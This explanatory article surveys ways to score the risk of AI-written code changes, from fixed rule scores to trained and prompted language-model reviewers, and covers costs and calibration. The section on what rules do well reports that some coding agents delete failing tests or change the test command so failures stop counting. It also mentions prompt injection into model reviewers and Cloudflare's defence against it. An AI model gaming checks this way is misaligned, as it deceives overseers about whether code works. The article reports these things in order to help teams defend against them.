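# Language Models as a Second Opinion on the Risk of AI-Written Code Changes

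## How fixed rules score the risk of a code change

A coding agent is a program in which a language model takes a task in plain words, edits the files of a software project, runs the tests and submits a change, which is a proposed edit to the codebase. Tools show a change as a diff, a list of the lines it adds and removes. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which GitLab calls a merge request and Meta calls a diff. An agent change is one that a coding agent wrote entirely or mostly.

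Before a change merges into the main version of the code, another developer normally reviews it by reading the diff, asking questions, requesting corrections, and then approving or rejecting it. GitLab's *Code Review Guidelines* require this for every merge request to the company's own product. Bad changes still get through. When one causes a failure in the running service, engineers call the failure an incident, and often the fastest repair is a revert, which undoes the merged change. Incidents and reverts also serve as the record of which changes were bad. This record is imperfect because teams also revert sound changes (for bad timing, say) and some defects stay in the code harmlessly for years.

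Agents have increased the number of code changes without increasing the number of people available to review them. At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, the four-week average rose from about 5,600 merge requests a week to over 8,700 as staff took up AI tools, and there were 10,952 in the week of March 23, 2026. The median wait for a first review there was already often a matter of hours, according to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* reports that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions in a morning and that more than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involve an agent, while the capacity of human reviewers has not grown to match.

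Studies disagree on how much human review agent changes get. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, describe some practitioners who call review the bottleneck and others who think human review has become unnecessary. In their sample of public GitHub projects, the share of merged agent changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, the usual figure for human-written changes. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), however, reports that 79 percent of agent pull requests in one dataset and 49 percent in another merged without any outside comment or review round. Part of the gap probably comes from how studies define review. In 40 percent of the agent changes that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the only reader was the developer who had started the agent,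 and a study can count that reading as a review or as an author checking their own work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that other agents do much of the reviewing of AI-generated pull requests. Human review of AI code may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

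A team with more code changes than it can read closely has to choose which ones get a careful human review. Teams commonly choose by using a rule score, a number that fixed rules compute from features of the change, such as its size and the files it touches. Because the rules are fixed, the same change always gets the same score.

### Origins, and how to count the errors

Engineers were scoring changes long before agents wrote any. Mockus and Weiss (2000), in *Predicting risk of software changes*, modelled the probability that a change to the software of a large telephone switch would cause a failure. Their predictors included the size of the change in lines and its diffusion, meaning how many separate parts of the system it touched. Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, extended the idea to more than 250,000 changes in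 eleven projects and gave it the name it still has, "just-in-time", because the warning arrives while the author still remembers the change. They used 14 factors in five groups:

- diffusion: the number of subsystems, directories and files, and how evenly the edit spreads over the files
- size: lines added, lines deleted, and the length of the files beforehand
- purpose: whether the change fixes a defect
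- history: how many developers had edited the files, how recently, and in how many separate changes
- experience: how many changes the author had made, overall, recently and in that subsystem

They identified bad past changes by tracing each bug fix back to the change that had last touched the repaired lines. They then fitted a statistical model to those outcomes to produce a trained risk score. A rule score, covered in the next section, uses the same kind of features, but people choose the weights. *Raise or Check?* (2026) still uses these features to decide which changes need extra automated testing for vulnerabilities.

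Any such check can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a defective change that the check lets through, and a false alarm is a sound change that it flags. Two ratios keep track of them:

- recall = defective changes flagged ÷ all defective changes
- precision = defective changes flagged ÷ all changes flagged

Across eleven projects, the model built by Kamei and colleagues caught an average of 64 percent of the changes that introduced defects (recall), and an average of 34 percent of the changes it flagged were defective (precision). The results for open source projects were slightly better, at 67 and 37 percent. The average open source project received 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 introduced a defect. By their calculation, the model flagged 3.4 changes a day, of which about 1.3 were defective and 2.1 were false alarms, and it missed roughly 0.6 defective changes. They thought developers could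 tolerate two needless checks a day.

That argument weakens as volume grows. If the same rates held for 8,700 changes a week, the model would flag over 3,000 of them, and some 1,900 would be false alarms. Precision also falls as defects become rarer. In the worked example, the model flags 67 percent of defective changes and about 28 percent of sound ones. If those two rates held but only 25 changes in 1,000 were defective, close to the proportion in one of the commercial projects, the model would flag 17 bad changes and some 270 good ones, a precision of about 6 percent. Youden's J, the share of defective changes flagged minus the share of sound changes flagged, is a steadier measure for comparing teams with different defect rates. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect check, and it is 0.39 in both cases here.

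In the same study, Kamei and colleagues also considered reviewers who have time to read only a fifth of all changed lines. Reviewers who read the changes in order of predicted risk, highest first, would reach 5 percent of the defective changes in the open source projects and 8 percent in the commercial ones. Picking changes at random would reach 20 percent. The likely reason is that large changes crowd the top of the list and use up the time, which could happen with any score that rises with size. Ranking changes by risk per changed line instead raised the figures to 28 and 43 percent. Small changes can also cause defects. Zeller's 2008 lecture slides, *Learning from Mistakes*, cite a finding by Purushothaman and Perry that 4 percent of one-line changes introduce a new error.

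### From a diff to a score

A rule scorer first excludes some of the changed files. Cloudflare removes lock files (machine-written lists of exact dependency versions), compressed scripts and other generated files before it counts anything, because a routine update can rewrite thousands of lines in them. It keeps database migrations, the scripts that alter a database's structure, because someone needs to read them even though tools often mark them as generated.

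The rules then apply a set of measurements to what remains. CorvidLabs' *Signals* documents an open-source scorer that uses eight measurements, each with a scale from 0 to 1 and a published weight.

| Signal | Weight | How the scorer sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive path | 0.20 | 1.0 for files that hold secrets, 0.9 for login code, 0.85 for payments, down to 0.55 for dependency lists |
| Missing test | 0.17 | 0.7 if code changed and no test did; 0.15 if a related test changed too |
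| Churn | 0.14 | recent commits to the file ÷ 40, at most 1 |
| Missing companion | 0.12 | 0.6 if the file that usually changes along with this one did not |
| Size | 0.11 | changed lines in the file ÷ 400, at most 1 |
| Ownership | 0.09 | 0.1 for two to four past authors, 0.35 for one, 0.6 for five or more |
| Past trouble | 0.09 | up to 0.8 if earlier commits to the file look like reverts or urgent fixes |
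| No declared owner | 0.08 | 0.6 if the project names owners for its files and this file has none |

The scorer treats a file as sensitive if its path contains a fragment such as `login`, `session` or `token`. If the team supplies a coverage report, which records the lines that the tests execute, the scorer uses a more precise test signal, the share of added lines that no test executes.

Other scorers also measure how evenly a change is spread across files. A plain count of files gives a score of ten both to an edit spread evenly over ten files and to one that changes 100 lines in one file and one line in each of nine others. Kamei and colleagues therefore used entropy, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the fraction of the changed lines in file k. If an edit changes 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files, its entropy is 1.46, which is 92 percent of the maximum for three files (log₂ 3, or 1.58).

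The scorer multiplies each signal by its weight and adds the results. One example is a three-line edit, with a related test beside it, to a login file that has a declared owner, three past authors, ten recent commits and no record of trouble. The sensitive path contributes 0.9 × 0.20, or 0.18. Churn adds 0.03, the test signal 0.02 and ownership 0.01, and size adds almost nothing. The file scores only about 0.25 out of 1, even though login code is the second most sensitive category in the scheme, because the scorer averages its sensitivity with low scores on the other signals.

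Cloudflare decides how many AI reviewers a merge request gets by applying thresholds, in order, to the raw counts of files and changed lines instead of to a weighted sum. A merge request with more than 50 files, or with any path that looks related to security, gets a full review by seven or more agents. Otherwise, one with up to 10 changed lines in up to 20 files gets a "trivial" review by two agents, and one with up to 100 lines in up to 20 files gets a "lite" review by four. Everything else gets the full review. The thresholds are cautious enough that about 60 percent of the reviews in the system's first month were full ones.

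The security clause in Cloudflare's rule is a floor, a minimum risk level that a rule sets for a sensitive area regardless of the rest of the score. Floors prevent dilution. For example, a team can add a one-line floor to ensure that no edit to login code goes through on a light check. Adjusting the weights to do the same would also raise the scores of many other changes.

### GitLab's signals and sensitive domains

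GitLab's published design, *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review*, combines all these parts. It criticizes rules that match file paths alone because they give a safe refactor of 50 files the same review requirements as a three-line change to critical login code. The design rates every merge request as low, medium, high or critical risk and explains the rating in plain language. The signals fall into four groups, and a fixed rule can compute only some of them.

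The semantic signals carry the most weight. They include changes to authentication or encryption logic, changes that break an interface other programs rely on, the number of services a change could affect, whether a change alters behaviour or only appearance, and whether the edited files belong together. A program can count affected services from a map of which code calls which, and it can detect a broken interface by comparing two versions of its formal description. But someone has to understand the code to know whether an edit alters what a login check permits, or whether twelve files in four directories serve one purpose.

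Fixed rules almost completely cover the structural signals, which are sensitive directories, shared libraries, and effects on other repositories. They also cover the history signals, which can be looked up in records GitLab already keeps, such as security scanner findings, failure rates of automated test runs, past incidents in the same area, the author's earlier commits to the files, and test coverage of the changed lines. The last group, code generation, has one signal so far, which is whether an AI assistant wrote most of the change. GitLab plans to weight this signal later by each tool's record of incidents and reverts.

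So rules handle the group with the most weight worst. This is less of a problem for the floors, which GitLab calls domain gates, because many of them need only a path or a keyword.

| Domain | What GitLab looks for | Minimum level | Can a fixed rule detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login, sessions, permissions | path patterns and the meaning of the change | High | Partly |
| Database migrations | `db/migrate/`, `.sql` files, migration classes | High | Yes |
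| Cryptography and secrets | `cipher`, `encrypt`, `kms`, `vault` and similar | Critical | Yes |
| Payments | `stripe`, `billing`, `charge`, code under card-security rules | Critical | Partly; "charge" has other meanings |
| Compliance, audit, personal data | `audit_event`, handling of retention and personal data | High | Partly |
| Infrastructure and deployment | `Dockerfile`, `*.tf`, `k8s`, `.gitlab-ci.yml` | High | Yes |

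Several gates can fire on one merge request, and the final level is never lower than the floor. Projects can add their own gates.

According to GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment* page for the first stage of the work, a language model reads the diff and answers one preset question per domain, with evidence. The model never gives a score, because a fixed function does the scoring. This design has not yet been tested in practice. According to the page, no merge request shows a risk level because nothing in the running code calls the scoring function.

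GitLab plans to identify agent-written changes by the account that opened the merge request. This works when the agent has its own account, but it misses changes that developers make with an agent in a terminal or editor and submit under their own names. *Who Approved This?* (2026), which examines coding agents and human accounts at a financial technology startup, points out that most research on agent changes draws on public repositories, where the agent's identity is often visible. The rule will probably miss more agent-written changes in a private company's repositories.

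### Which early signals predicted rejection

Rules written for human authors may not suit agents. One detailed test of this on sensitive code is *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which started from 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in popular GitHub projects. The researchers searched the titles and descriptions for security words and read all 2,598 matches. Only 1,293, just under half, concerned security. Every match for words such as "encryption" and "vulnerability" did, but the rate was between 13 and 37 percent for "patch", "compliance" and "token", so any floor that fires on a common word may raise many false alarms.

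Of these pull requests, 1,130 had closed, and maintainers had rejected 435 of them (38.5 percent), closing them without merging. Siddiq and colleagues then examined which signals available at submission were associated with rejection. Title length had the strongest association, with a coefficient of 0.316 in a logistic regression; rejected pull requests had titles of 60 characters on average, against 53 for merged ones. Description length had a coefficient of 0.049. A security word in the title was weakly associated with merging (−0.054). Rejected changes were also larger, at 2,720 changed lines on average against 1,873. The paper lists "size" as a separate predictor, but according to its methods, the models had no count of changed lines, and "size" meant the number of words in the description.

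These signals predicted little. The two models that used them were right on 58 and 61 percent of the pull requests held back for testing, which is no better than always answering "merged", since maintainers had merged about 62 percent of that test set. Classifiers trained on the full wording of titles and descriptions did better, with accuracy of up to 71 percent. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, identified only 18 percent of the rejected pull requests, but it too received only the title and description, not the code.

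Sensitive areas may still matter. Every pull request in the sample concerned security, so a security word could hardly separate one from another. Rejection is also an imperfect sign of a defect, because maintainers close pull requests that are too long, duplicate other work or arrive at a bad time, and they merge some that turn out to be broken. And the reason to set a minimum risk score for login code is the damage a failure would do, even if such changes fail no more often than others. The study does undermine the hope that a few sensibly weighted surface features will pick out the agent changes that a careful maintainer would refuse.

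### One rubric and three changes

A small rubric makes the strengths and failures of rule scoring easier to see. It is an illustration, simpler than anything a company would run, and it adds up four items:

- 1 point for every full 400 changed lines, at most 3
- 1 point for every subsystem beyond the first, at most 2
- 3 points if the change touches a sensitive path
- 2 points if no test changed

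A total score of 0 to 2 is low risk, 3 to 5 is medium, and 6 or more is high. Changes to login code are rated at least high, whatever their score.

In the first change, **the rename**, an agent gives a widely used function a clearer name, which changes 1,200 lines in 50 files across several subsystems. Behaviour stays the same, so the agent touches no tests. **The session change** alters three lines in a login file and includes a test. **The query change** edits six lines in a shared helper that builds database queries, and also includes a test. The edit removes a filter that kept each customer's data separate, so after the merge one customer's search can return another customer's records.

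| | The rename | The session change | The query change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra subsystems | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive path | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No test changed | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Level from the total | High | Medium | Low |
| Level after the floor | High | High | Low |
| Outcome | False alarm | Goes to a careful reader | Miss |

The rename scores points for its size, so a reviewer spends an hour on a harmless change. The session change would have been rated medium on points alone, but the floor raises its rating, so a person will review its three lines whether or not they are correct. The query change scores no points, although it is by far the worst of the three.

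Real scorers do not do much better than this simple rubric on the query change. Under Cloudflare's thresholds, the change would get one of the two lighter reviews, trivial or lite depending on how many lines the test adds, as long as nothing in the helper's file path suggests security. CorvidLabs' published weights count how often a file is edited and by how many people, so a helper with 40 recent commits and six past authors would score about 0.22, nearly as much as the login file above. GitLab's design would add to the score for a shared library with many callers. But all of these points depend on the helper file, not on what the edit does to it, so an edit that corrected the spelling of six comments in the same file, with the same test, would get the same points.

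### What the rules do well, and what they cannot tell

Rule scores are still useful. Kurup, Suh and colleagues, working at Amazon, found that a well-chosen set of features from the diff captures meaningful signs of risk. Rule scores also have practical advantages that are hard to get any other way. Two teams that run the same scorer on the same change get the same number, and so does an auditor a year later. Scoring takes very little computing, and the scorer from CorvidLabs needs no model or network connection. Anyone who disputes a score can see which signal produced it and argue about that signal.

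A persuasive description also cannot change the score if the rules ignore prose. An agent writes its own pull request description, usually a fluent one, but calling the query change a minor cleanup does not alter the number of lines or the path of the file. Rules that use the wording are easier to manipulate. Kamei and colleagues decided whether a change was a bug fix by looking for words such as "fix" and "bug" in the author's message, and an author who knows that can choose other words.

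An agent can also satisfy the letter of a rule without any intent to deceive. A large change scores less in total when it is split into five small ones. The test item in the rubric above is even weaker, because it counts a deleted test as a changed test, so deleting one lowers the change's risk score by two points. GitHub warns that when an agent's change fails the automated checks, some agents remove the failing tests or alter the test command so that a failure no longer counts. Counting removed and skipped tests separately can fix the scoring problem, and GitHub recommends treating any weakening of the checks as a reason to block the merge.

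There is no such repair for the query change, which removes a customer filter. A scorer reduces a diff to a few values, such as the number of lines and folders changed and whether the path matches a pattern. Two edits with the same values get the same score, and removing a customer filter produces the same values as removing a stray log message. A team that anticipated this defect could write a rule that flags any deleted line containing `customer_id`, but the rule would work only as long as every filter used that name and nobody moved the filter into a function called something else. The errors GitHub considers most dangerous in agent code are of the same kind. They include a missing permission check on a path that no test reaches and a count that is off by one at the end of a page of results, and in both cases the code compiles and passes every test.

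Human reviewers avoid the difficulty by reading the code. GitLab's guidelines let authors skip a step of review for small, straightforward changes, and give as one example a tiny refactor that doesn't change behaviour. The six-line query change, with a title like "simplify query helper", looks like such a refactor, and a reviewer can only discover that it isn't one by working out what the deleted line did.

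## Ways to ask a language model how risky a change is

A language model can read the deleted line in the query change and work out what it did, which a rule cannot do. Its judgement of the risk serves as a second opinion alongside the rule score. A team can get this opinion in three ways: train a model on past changes to output a risk score, have a model measure the change and an ordinary classifier score it, or prompt a general-purpose model to review the change as a colleague would. These methods need very different amounts of data and money, and only prompting produces an explanation in plain words.

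### Training a model on past incidents

The best-documented trained score is Meta's Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a serious incident. Meta wanted it for code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping season when teams stop merging to avoid breaking anything. According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali et al., 2024), release engineers at first decided what to freeze, and experts later picked risky file paths. Meta then switched to a logistic regression, a formula that weighed about a dozen features, such as the number of files and the author's past changes, but, like a rule score, did not use the code itself.

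Abreu and colleagues compared this regression with language models on changes from one part of the company. The training data contained 855,282 changes, of which 1,981 had caused an incident. The test data came from later months and contained 181,052 changes and 305 incidents. Experts at Meta trace every incident to its cause, so these labels are more reliable than the usual ones, which researchers get by working backwards from bug fixes.

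The language models received the title, the test plan and the diff. The researchers fine-tuned them, which means they trained existing models further on examples of one task. Each example was a past change followed by a 1 if it had caused an incident and a 0 if it had not. The score for a new change is the probability that the model assigns to "1" as the next piece of text, so the model doesn't have to write an answer.

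The measure of success was the share of incidents caught when Meta held back only the riskiest changes. Holding back 5, 10 or 50 percent of changes at random would, on average, catch the same percentage of incidents.

| Model | Riskiest 5% held back | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT, an older and smaller type of language model, fine-tuned | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
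| Code Llama 34B, not fine-tuned on incidents | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
| Code Llama 34B, fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| Code Llama 13B with extra training on diffs, not fine-tuned on incidents | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| Code Llama 13B with extra training on diffs, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Without fine-tuning, the ability to read code was not enough for either Llama version to beat the regression. In these versions, the researchers left the Llama models unchanged and used the incident data only to train a small separate classifier on the models' internal representation of each change. After fine-tuning, the smaller Llama model performed best, probably because Meta had already trained it on past diffs as well as ordinary code. With a tenth of changes held back in another part of the company, it caught 39.4 percent of 160 incidents, compared with 26.3 percent for the regression.

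A tenth of the test changes is about 18,100. Holding back that many would have caught 129 incidents with the best model and 85 with the regression. Even with the best model, Meta would have stopped about 140 changes for each incident prevented. That is acceptable during a freeze, when the alternative is to stop every change, but it is a poor basis for telling an author that a change is bad.

Those models are no longer in use, but the score is widely used. Meta reported in August 2025 that it had 19 uses, including choosing reviewers and tests. Meta also reported that during one sensitive period in 2024, engineers merged over 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example target for the score, which is to catch 60 percent of incident-causing changes while flagging 10 percent of all changes, but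 it provides no test data for that figure.

Its main weakness is that it gives no reasons. The review page at Meta can show an engineer the message "predicts high risk based on diff content", which doesn't help the engineer fix the change. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, tried to address this using a newer version of the score, built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They highlighted the blocks of the diff that the model had weighted most heavily, as measured by its attention values. In 53.85 percent of cases, the top two blocks included a line that had caused the outage. Those two blocks made up 26 percent of the changed lines on average.

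This is weak evidence that the highlights help. Nearly all the percentages in the study are multiples of 1/26, so the test set may have held as few as 26 changes. The study also doesn't compare the highlights with two blocks chosen at random. Of 55 engineers' responses, 48 were negative, and some complained about highlighted test files and boilerplate. A deeper problem is that high attention can mean that a block made the change look safer.

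Teams without Meta's records can start from public data. In *DRS-OSS*, Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus (2025) released an open-source scorer built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They trained it on ApacheJIT, a public collection of changes to Apache projects, labeled by whether they introduced bugs. The model reads the author's message, the diff and twelve measurements similar to those of Kamei and colleagues. Language models compare raw numbers poorly, so the tool first converts each measurement to a level from "very low" to "very high". Training took about two weeks on one 20 GB graphics processor.

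On the most recent tenth of the data, DRS-OSS had a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.49. The paper reports an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.64 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.89, which is the chance that a randomly chosen defective change scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. It also reports that the riskiest 5, 10 and 30 percent of changes contained 31.5, 50.3 and 86.4 percent of the defective ones.

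Some of these figures are inconsistent. The stated precision and recall give an F1 of 0.62, the same as the best earlier model in the comparison. Together with the reported accuracy, they also imply that about 19 percent of the test changes were defective, so the riskiest 5 percent could contain at most 26 percent of the defects. The high defect rate also inflates the precision. If 2 changes in 1,000 were bad, roughly the rate of incidents at Meta, the same model would have a precision below 1 percent.

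### Having a model measure the change

A language model can also do the measuring and leave the judgement to something simpler. Kurup, Suh and colleagues, in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, tested this in 2026 at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, which freezes changes during live sports. Their system works in four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, reads the changed code and reports counts, such as functions, levels of nesting, possible paths through the code, and lines added and deleted.
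2. The same model sorts the change into one of four types, such as a bug fix or an adaptation to something new.
3. Conventional style checkers count violations in 13 categories. The researchers did not use the language model here because they wanted consistent results.
4. XGBoost, a classifier that adds up many small decision trees, turns the 28 features into a score, and the system flags any change above 0.2.

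Kurup and colleagues had written scripts to count functions and nesting, but the scripts broke easily and each programming language needed its own. With a language model, one prompt covered Java, Kotlin and TypeScript. On 60 samples, the model's counts had a correlation of 0.73 with the scripts' counts, so the two tended to rise and fall together but did not match exactly.

The researchers trained the classifier on 149 commits (saved sets of edits) that had caused incidents and 2,831 that had not. They also trained and tested it separately on 22,300 changes from ApacheJIT.

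| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Video | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| ApacheJIT | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Average of the two | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

They then removed groups of features to see which ones mattered, a procedure called ablation. F1 at Prime Video was 0.81 with only the measures of code structure, 0.74 with only the type of change and the style violations, and 0.57 with only the measures of size. Removing the measures of size left F1 unchanged at 0.85. A team that gives most of its rule points to changed lines may therefore predict risk better with a few measures of complexity.

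The same study also tested prompting language models to judge changes directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the diff, the description, the extracted features, some business context and six labelled examples. Its recall at Prime Video was 0.78, about the same as the classifier's, but its precision was only 0.16 because it flagged about a quarter of all commits. Newer models may do better, as Sonnet 4.5 did better than Sonnet 3.7. Unlike the classifier, however, none of these prompted models had learned how rare incidents were at Prime Video.

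The classifier's own figures are probably too good. The researchers split the data at random instead of by date, so the classifier could learn from changes made after the ones it had to judge. The 149 bad commits also came from only 100 code reviews, so commits from the same review could appear in both the training and test data. Results on ApacheJIT suggest how large the effect could be. Kurup and colleagues used a sample in which 5 percent of changes were defective. At that rate, DRS-OSS, which its makers tested only on later changes, would have a precision of about 0.18 instead of 0.69. The samples differ in other ways too, but a team that copies the method should test it on later changes before trusting it.

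GitLab's planned design resembles this method but needs no record of past outcomes, because it uses a fixed scoring function instead of the trained classifier.

### Prompting a model to review the change

A model reviewer is a language model prompted to read a change and judge it. It needs no training data, so a team can set one up in an afternoon, but how well it works depends on several choices.

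**How much code to include.** The diff alone takes little compute to process and is often enough. In *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), experienced engineers checked 1,505 review comments and noted what a reviewer needed to see to make each one. The diff was enough for 754 comments, while 518 needed the rest of the file and 233 needed other files or the pull request's description. The query change may belong to the last group. The diff shows that a customer filter was removed, but only the calling code shows whether something else still filters by customer.

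More context can also make a review worse. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) found that all eight models tested did better with a short prompt containing the diff and a summary than with a slightly longer one that added test signatures and notes on behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the repository as an agent, its precision rose from 9 to 40 percent, but its recall fell from 43 to 10 percent. These models are about a year old, and the effect differed between them, so a team has to test these options on the model it will use. Cloudflare's AI reviewers start from the changed files and search the codebase when they need to, so the prompt isn't filled with code that may not matter.

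**Knowledge of the task.** A reviewer who doesn't know what the author was asked to do can only check whether the code is sound in general. Coding agents leave a full record of the request, their own messages, and every command and test result. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave a reviewer based on GPT-5.6 Sol such records for 339 agent changes and counted how many of 882 known problems it reported. A model had compiled the list of problems by comparing each change with a reference solution.

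With only the diff and the repository, the reviewer found 23 percent of the problems. Adding the complete record, of which the reviewer opened only about a tenth, raised this to 26 percent. Adding just the request and the agent's messages instead raised it to 29 percent. The best method found 30 percent by having the reviewer first turn the record into a list of specific questions and then check each one against the code. For the 51 problems that explained why a change failed its tests, this method raised recall from 23 to 40 percent.

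One example shows why the record helps. While adding a feature to a Python library that converts data, an agent mentioned that users' custom conversion functions would still work. The reviewer checked this claim with a small test and found that the new code skipped those functions. But the study can't separate the value of the task description from that of the agent's messages, because the reviewer got either both or neither. It also didn't measure false alarms.

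A description can also mislead a model reviewer. Cloudflare strips merge request text of any markup that its prompts use to separate sections, so that nobody can slip in instructions to the reviewer.

**One prompt or several.** Cloudflare first gave a model the diff and a general request to find bugs. It returned many vague suggestions, imaginary syntax errors and advice to add error handling that was already there. The company now uses up to seven specialised reviewers, for areas such as security, performance and documentation. Each reviewer's prompt lists what to flag and what to ignore. The security reviewer, for instance, is told to ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the prompts. Cloudflare also changed the models and added a checking step, so its experience doesn't show how much the specialisation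 itself contributed.

Limiting the number of issues a model reports is a risky way to reduce noise. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) found that models asked for only the most important issue in each block of a diff could leave out problems they would otherwise have reported.

**The form of the answer.** Free text is useful to the author, but a program can't act on it reliably. A program can easily act on a number, but the number is hard to interpret. Abreu and colleagues decided against prompting for a risk score because a model has no fixed scale of risk, so a 7 for one change may not mean the same as a 7 for another. Categories with written definitions are a good compromise. Cloudflare's reviewers label a finding critical if it will cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it, a warning if it is a measurable regression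 or a concrete risk, and a suggestion otherwise. Any critical finding blocks the merge, but a single warning does not.

**Checking the findings.** Models report problems that don't exist, so many designs have a second pass that tries to disprove each finding. At Cloudflare, a coordinating model merges duplicates, drops speculative findings and checks uncertain ones against the source code. The second pass can only remove findings, so it reduces false alarms but doesn't catch problems the first pass missed.

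### A worked design and what reviews cost

Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a commercial service that combines most of these choices. When a pull request opens, several agents examine the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks every candidate finding against how the code behaves. The service removes duplicates and posts the remaining findings on the relevant lines, each with its reasoning and one of three labels: "important" for a bug to fix before merging, "nit" for a minor issue, and "pre-existing" for a bug that the pull request did not introduce.

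Teams adjust the reviewer through a file of plain instructions in the repository. The sample file in the documentation covers the query change. Under its rules, database queries without a proper scope count as important, and the reviewer must always check that queries are limited to the caller's own tenant, the customer whose data the caller may read. Teams can also use the file to require evidence, such as the exact file and line behind any claim about behaviour.

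The service publishes a count of findings by severity, but it never blocks a merge or gives the change an overall risk level. A team that wants a second opinion on risk has to derive a rating from the counts itself, for example by rating any change with an "important" finding as high. A review that crashes or times out ends with the same neutral result as a completed one, so the team's program must distinguish a missing review from a clean one. A list of bugs also doesn't cover every risk. A database migration can be free of bugs and still be dangerous to run, which is a reason to keep the floors.

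Prices vary widely with the design.

| Design | Date of figures | Time per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: one reviewer, diff and repository | September 2026 prices | about 2 minutes (medians) | $0.36–0.56 (medians) |
| The same, with the request and the agent's messages | September 2026 prices | 2–3 minutes | $0.45–0.60 |
| The same, with a list of questions from the full record | September 2026 prices | 3–7 minutes | $1.13–2.06 |
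| Cloudflare: two to seven or more agents | March–April 2026 | 3 min 39 s (median) | $1.19 on average; $0.20 for trivial changes, $1.68 for full reviews |
| Anthropic: parallel agents with verification | after July 2026 | 20 minutes on average | $15–25 on average |

A company with 8,700 changes a week would spend about $10,000 a week to review each change once at Cloudflare's average cost per review, or $174,000 at $20 per review. Reviewing again after every correction multiplies the cost, and Cloudflare's system reviews the average merge request 2.7 times. Large teams therefore have good reason to use a rule-based score to choose which changes get the expensive review.

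### Why "8 out of 10" is not a probability

Many teams ask the model how sure it is. Meta's RADAR system for approving low-risk changes includes a model reviewer that sorts every edit into safe and risky categories. According to Adams and colleagues, the reviewer can accept a change only if it finds no risk signal and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

That 8 is text the model generates in reply to the prompt, and it isn't calibrated to how often similar changes fail in the company's codebase. It shouldn't be read as an 80 percent chance that the change is safe. If it were, one in five changes at that level would cause harm, about 100 times the usual rate of incidents at Meta. A threshold of 8 can still be useful, but a team needs data on the outcomes of scored changes to know how much risk it represents.

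A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that predictions made with 80 percent confidence are correct 80 percent of the time. The confidence that models state in words is often poorly calibrated. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that these figures are mostly between 80 and 100 percent and mostly multiples of 5. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) also found that they cluster on a few round numbers. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of about 98 percent and was right about 82 percent of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the test. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better.

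A badly calibrated estimate can still rank cases usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model for its chances of settling each of 100 open conjectures in mathematics. Its estimates were far too high, but the area under the ROC curve was 0.71, so it usually gave higher chances to the problems it went on to solve. By contrast, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work that found stated confidence uninformative in all seven leading models tested. None of these tests involved the risk of code changes, so a team has to check for itself whether a model's estimates usefully rank its changes by risk.

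The way to find out is to run the reviewer on past changes whose outcomes are known. Suppose a team does this with 3,000 merged changes, asks for a confidence from 0 to 10 that each one is safe, and then looks up which ones it later reverted. These figures are invented:

| Stated confidence | Changes | Later reverted | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 700 | 21 | 3% |
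| 7 or less | 300 | 36 | 12% |

For this team, a score of 8 means a 3 percent risk of a revert. The team can use the observed rates directly or fit a curve through them. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) lists the standard methods. Platt scaling turns a score s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)), using the a and b that best fit the outcomes. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises, which is more flexible but needs more data. Neither method can correct a score that ranks the changes in the wrong order.

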